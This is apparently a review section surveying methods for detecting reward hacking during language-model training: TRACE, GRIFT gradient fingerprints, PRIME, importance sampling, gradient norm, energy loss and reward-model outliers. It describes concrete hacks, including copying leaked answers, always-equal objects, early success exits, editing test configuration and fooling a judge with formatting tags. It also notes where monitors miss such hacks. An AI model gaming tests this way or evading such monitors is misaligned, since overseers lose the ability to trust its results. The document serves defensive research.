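Checking a sample of rollouts reveals a hack only if the hack fails the check. Without such a check, developers can read the model's written reasoning, but a policy may copy an answer leaked in the prompt and still write out a plausible solution. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence of hacking in how the model arrives at a response.

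### Cutting the reasoning short

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, assume that exploiting a loophole takes less work than solving the task. Their method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), measures how early in its reasoning a model could already earn the reward:

1. Cut the reasoning off at several points along its length.
2. Force the model to answer at each cut, and average the proxy reward over several answers.
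3. Plot this average against the share of the reasoning that was left, and take the area under the curve.

If the average rewards with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reasoning are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, the area under the reward curve is about 0.28. A policy that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for an area of about 0.98. Prediction depth applies a similar idea to the layers of an image network.

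In one experiment, each prompt contained the answer to its math problem, disguised as the problem's ID number. The TRACE score rose sharply once the policy began to use the leak, while the score of a policy trained without the leak stayed flat. Reasoning length and KL divergence from the starting policy changed similarly in both runs. The comparison is useful because few studies of hacking signals include a clean run.

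TRACE also detected a hack that barely changed the policy's reasoning. The checker accepted any negative number, so the policy worked through the problem as usual and put a minus sign in front of its answer. A language model that read the reasoning missed many of these cases, but when TRACE cut the reasoning short, the policy was already giving negative answers.

The alarm threshold is the model's average score before training, so it is too high if that model already exploits the loophole. A model can also score high without exploiting a loophole if it guesses the answer to a multiple-choice question before reasoning, or learns during training to keep writing after it has found the answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest correcting for the second effect by measuring how much the score rises on questions known to have no loophole.

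### Gradient fingerprints

A response's gradient shows how the parameters would have to change to make that response more likely. If hacks on different problems work in the same way, their gradients should point in similar directions, as they did for the shared wrong answers in Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication experiment. A different team, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, built a detector called GRIFT on this idea. It works on a set of responses from one checkpoint:

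1. Choose five layers of the model, namely those that change the internal representation of the responses most.
2. Add a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, to each chosen layer. For each response, compute the gradient of its likelihood with respect to the adapters alone.
3. Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix, which compresses it to 1,024 numbers while roughly preserving its geometry. Then scale the result to length 1. This is the response's fingerprint.
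4. Sort all the fingerprints into two clusters, so that each belongs to the cluster with the nearer centre.
5. Ask an expert to read the 16 responses closest to each centre and decide which cluster contains the hacks.
6. Score every response by its distance from the two centres.

If d_h is a response's squared distance from the centre of the hacking cluster and d_n is its squared distance from the centre of the other cluster, its score is e^(−d_h)/(e^(−d_h) + e^(−d_n)). A response with d_h = 0.5 and d_n = 1.2 scores 0.67, so it is more likely a hack than not.

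The mathematics and programming prompts leaked the answer. To find out which responses were hacks, the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model still succeeded. The logic questions were multiple-choice and had no planted leak. There, a hack was a right answer with faulty reasoning, as judged by GPT-5. The table gives F1 scores for GRIFT, TRACE and a language model that read the responses:

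| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | About 80% | About 60% | About 40% |
| Programming | About 80% | About 60% | About 10% |
| Mathematics, steps 5 to 15 | 67–77% | At most 53% | At most 43% |

In mathematics, GRIFT scored 77% at step 5, well before hacks dominated; by step 20, they made up 92% of responses. Clustering the model's internal representations instead of its gradients scored only 65%, which suggests the gradients contain additional information. The text monitors were Qwen2.5 models with 32 or 72 billion parameters, and a current model would probably do better.

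All three methods were tested on the same tasks, although only GRIFT had an expert's help. The absolute F1 scores are harder to interpret, partly because the paper does not specify whether they measure success at finding hacks or at finding honest responses. GRIFT scored 83% on logic and 77% on mathematics. In samples from step 5, 226 of 258 logic responses and 109 of 370 mathematics responses were hacks. If F1 measures success at finding hacks, calling every response a hack would score 93% on logic and 46% on mathematics. If it measures success at finding honest responses, calling every response honest would score 22% on logic and 83% on mathematics. If these samples are typical, GRIFT clearly beats a trivial rule on one task and loses to it on the other under either reading.

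GRIFT's F1 in mathematics fell to 16% at step 20. Wang, Pham and colleagues explain that the clustering method tends to form groups of similar size, so it works badly once more than 90% of responses are hacks. They consider this a minor problem because hacking is obvious by then. On the logic questions, the fingerprints formed a third group by step 25, which two clusters could not represent.

The method could have more trouble with a clean run, in which no hacking occurs. It always produces two clusters, and the researchers label as hacking whichever one the expert finds less honest. Applied literally, this rule would label one cluster as hacking even if every response were honest. An expert could refuse to label either cluster that way, but Wang, Pham and colleagues report no test on a clean run, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

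The expert's judgment also matters, and in the experiments the expert was a language model that did not know what the loophole was. In programming, it judged 94–100% of the responses it read from the better cluster to be honest, but only 55–59% of that cluster passed when the researchers replaced the leaked answers. In the other cluster, 9–10% passed, so the expert had chosen correctly between the two, but a developer who trusted the better cluster would have kept many hacks.

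Gradient length alone did not separate hacks from honest responses. In mathematics, the average length was 0.23 for hacks and 0.24 for honest responses at step 5, and 0.27 and 0.22 at step 10, with standard deviations of about 0.1. GRIFT discards the length when it scales the fingerprints, so it uses only direction.

Unlike VoG, which follows a picture across checkpoints, GRIFT compares responses at a single checkpoint, so it does not test whether hacking has a distinctive trajectory. A developer could compute fingerprints throughout a run and look for the step where a new cluster appears, but the published experiments evaluate each checkpoint separately.

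GRIFT helped to repair a policy. The researchers stopped training before hacks dominated, sampled new responses, and fine-tuned the policy on those that earned the reward and that GRIFT rated as honest. True accuracy in mathematics rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 35.0% when TRACE selected the responses and 32.0% when they were selected at random. Continuing the original training instead reduced true accuracy to 5.7%. In programming, selection with GRIFT raised true accuracy from 19.6% to 23.3%, while selection with TRACE or at random lowered it.

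### Whether a model can explain why a wrong program would pass

GRIFT needs examples of hacks to compare with honest responses. A warning could come earlier if a model learns how to exploit its tests before it regularly does so. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) calls this ability PRIME.

One experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open coding model, on programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. A program could pass by returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, exiting early with a success code, or changing a configuration file of the testing software. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on these tests and less than 10% on a complete set of tests.

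At every checkpoint, they showed the model the same problems with the same finished programs, and asked three questions:

- Does the program solve the task?
- Would a limited set of tests accept it?
- If it could pass without solving the task, how?

Two other language models scored each answer from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of known hacks on which the model got at least 4 for all three answers. The judges scored how clear and specific the answers were, without seeing any test results, so a confident but wrong answer could also score well.

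The three abilities appeared in order, and all of them came before frequent hacking:

| Event | Approximate step |
|---|---|
| Assessing whether a program is correct | 27 |
| Predicting what the tests will accept | 47 |
| Explaining how an exploit works | 103 |
| PRIME score reaches 0.35 | 124 |
| Hacking rate is at least 25% at two evaluations in a row | 164 |

The first three rows give the step at which each ability passed a threshold of 0.25. The last row is the study's definition of onset, so the PRIME score gave about 40 steps of warning. Beigi and colleagues call the threshold of 0.35 descriptive, and nearby values gave the same order of events. A developer would have to choose the threshold before the run.

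Any quantity that rises during training will appear to predict a later rise in hacking. To address this, they grouped 200 checkpoints from before the onset by their current hacking rate as well as their PRIME score. These are the average hacking rates 20 steps later:

| Current hacking rate | Low PRIME score | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

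A checkpoint that hardly hacked but had a high PRIME score was therefore followed by more hacking than one that already hacked 15–30% of the time but had a low score. This is good evidence that the questions measure something the current hacking rate does not. Some of the difference may still come from when the checkpoints were taken, because high-scoring checkpoints probably tend to be later in the run and closer to the onset of hacking.

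The forecast also assumes that the tests remain exploitable. At step 180, when the hacking rate was 40%, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training the copy on the complete tests. The hacking rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73, so a developer who had fixed the tests would still have seen an alarm. When the researchers restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, hacking reached its onset again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The score therefore seems to measure a model's ability to hack, and whether the model uses that ability depends on the reward.

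When the researchers closed only two of the three loopholes, the policy moved to the remaining one. It became better at explaining that exploit 12 to 17 steps before it started using it more often. This warning was shorter than the original 40 steps, as one might expect from a model that had already learned to hack.

Beigi and colleagues also looked for the three abilities in the model's internal activity while it read the questions. For each ability, they took the average activity on examples where the model's answer scored high and subtracted the average where it scored low. They then measured how strongly each checkpoint's activity pointed in the resulting direction. The abilities appeared in this activity at steps 22, 43 and 96, slightly earlier than in the answers. But the directions came from step 200, after hacking had become common, so a developer could not have calculated them in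 time. The progress measures that Nanda and colleagues used for grokking have the same drawback.

Removing these directions from the model's activity lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary programming tasks fell only from 61% to 59%. This suggests that the measured abilities contribute to hacking rather than merely accompany it. Ordinary failures became more common under the flawed tests, so the model did not become better at solving those tasks.

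The questions do not require the model to admit to hacking, which is an advantage over reading its reasoning. About a third of the model's ability to explain exploits did not show up in the reasoning it wrote while solving the problems. But the score depends on a collection of known hacks, and the experiments covered only three planted loopholes. It is unclear how well the score would predict an exploit the developers had not thought of.

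### Estimating the rate of hacks that are too rare to observe

EleutherAI tried to estimate the probability of a hack directly. If a policy hacks once in a million attempts, a few thousand rollouts will almost certainly contain no example. Importance sampling avoids this problem by giving the model the beginning of a line of reasoning that tends to lead to a hack, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to write that beginning by itself. Suppose 10% of such beginnings lead to a hack, and the model is 10,000 times less likely than their source to write them. The estimated hacking rate is then 0.1 × 0.0001, or one in 100,000.

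The beginnings have to resemble what the model might write. EleutherAI therefore fine-tuned a copy of the model on programs that exploit their tests, with no reasoning included, and then let the copy reason before answering. Its reasoning often led to exploits but still resembled the original model's, because the fine-tuning had not directly changed how the copy reasoned.

The experiment used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-OSS 20B on 14 kinds of exploit. The aim was to predict from the first few checkpoints which *other* kinds of exploit the model would later use in more than 10% of its responses. The slope of the estimated probability over training predicted this with an AUC of 0.90 from the first two checkpoints and 1.00 from the first three. With beginnings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the AUCs were only 0.27 and 0.52.

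There were only 16 cases, six of them positive. A random ranking would be perfect about once in 8,000 tries, so the result is unlikely to be luck, but the task was easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from control models trained on unrelated data, so the method mostly had to recognize which model had been trained to exploit tests. The other two came from the same training run as the positive cases. Supervised fine-tuning also provides the exploits in advance, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning has to find them.

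The estimated probabilities were inaccurate early in training. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 3 in a billion, while the observed rate was about 3 in 10,000. At a later checkpoint, when the true rate was 35%, the estimate was 1.4, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The method therefore cannot show that hacks are too rare to matter in a planned run, even if the trend in its estimates turns out to be useful.

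The early estimates were too low because the method assumes that a model reasons about an exploit before carrying it out, but 35 of 56 exploits at step 15 had no exploit-related words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. By step 44, only about one in six lacked such words. The first exploits looked accidental, and deliberate ones became common later.

Beigi and colleagues saw a similar change in reinforcement learning. At step 40, the model's reasoning treated 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, this had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the model wrote that the program was wrong. Detectors that look for an intention to cheat may therefore miss the first hacks, which training then reinforces.

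### The length of the policy gradient

Training already computes the policy gradient at every step, so recording its length, or norm, takes almost no extra compute. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) connects this norm to reward hacking through sharp maxima, where a small change in the parameters causes a large drop in the reward. Sharp maxima make it more likely that a proxy gives very different rewards to two nearly identical responses. The true rewards of such responses should be similar, so the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them.

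Their proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, and text generation has neither, but they also tested the idea on language models. In one run, a small Qwen2.5 model solved grade-school math problems and a larger model judged its answers. The small model learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and made-up formatting tags. As this began, the gradient norm increased and true accuracy collapsed.

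This is compatible with the GRIFT experiments, in which gradient length failed to separate hacks from honest responses. GRIFT measures the gradient of a single response's likelihood, while the policy gradient combines many responses and weights them by their rewards.

The norm also rises for other reasons. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a model to summarize posts, they periodically reset the reference policy from which the KL divergence is measured. After every reset, the norm jumped while the reward was increasing quickly, then fell along with the reward model's errors after the reward levelled off. Fast learning can therefore raise the norm without any hacking. The norm also depends on how much rewards vary within groups, so if every rollout earned full reward through the same hack, the part of the gradient that comes from rewards would be zero.

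Ackermann and colleagues warn that if a proxy reward has a flat maximum in the wrong place, a low gradient norm could be misleading, and pushing the norm down could cause reward hacking. They did not observe this, but the possibility is a reason to be careful with exploits that work on every problem.

They mainly aimed to prevent hacking, so they subtracted a multiple of the squared gradient norm from the training objective, which steers the policy towards flatter regions. With a model as judge, the smaller policy's true accuracy was 41.0% with this penalty, 20.7% without any regularization and 24.2% with the usual KL penalty. For a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, the figures were 67.8%, 1.9% and 55.5% respectively. These results are stronger evidence that sharpness is linked to hacking than that the gradient norm can be used to detect it.

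### Energy loss and unusual representations

Two further measurements come from training on human preferences, where a reward model supplies the proxy reward. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures energy loss in the policy's final layer. For each token, this is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers that enter the layer, minus the same sum for the numbers that leave it. If (3, −2) enters and (1, −1) leaves for one token, the energy loss is 5 − 2 = 3. The paper averages this over all the tokens in a response.

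Energy loss increased gradually during reinforcement learning in every model the researchers tested. It increased more in responses that GPT-4 identified as hacks, which were typically repetitive or overly cautious. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a higher energy loss lowers the limit on how closely a response can depend on its prompt. This might explain why hacks are often generic.

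Average energy loss rises in any case, so a developer would have to know how much of an increase is normal for that model and task. A hack that depends closely on its prompt, such as copying a leaked answer, might not raise it at all. Miao, Zhang and colleagues used energy loss mainly as a penalty during training. On one set of general instructions, GPT-4 preferred the penalized Llama 3 model's responses in 68% of comparisons and the ordinarily trained model's in 12%.

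The other measurement is taken inside the reward model. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to compress each response into a short list of numbers, keeping only what helps predict human preferences. They then measured how far each new response's numbers lay from those of responses the policy gave before reinforcement learning.

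For this they used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the original responses spread in each direction. If their standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 10 in another, uncorrelated direction, a shift of 5 gives a distance of 5 in the first and 0.5 in the second. A response is an outlier if less than 1% of a normal distribution would lie farther out. Developers can calculate the share of outliers in each batch throughout a run as a measure of how severe the hacking is.

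Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as hacks were much further from the original responses than normal ones. Ordinary reward models did not show this pattern, so a developer would need to have trained a compressed reward model from the start. The tests covered familiar failures such as repetition and excessive caution. The method could also wrongly flag a new and better way of answering, and it would miss a hack that resembles the original responses.

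Penalizing these distances during training also improved the policies in most comparisons. Any such signal may stop being informative once training penalizes it, because the policy can learn to hack in ways the signal does not detect. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect this would happen with TRACE.
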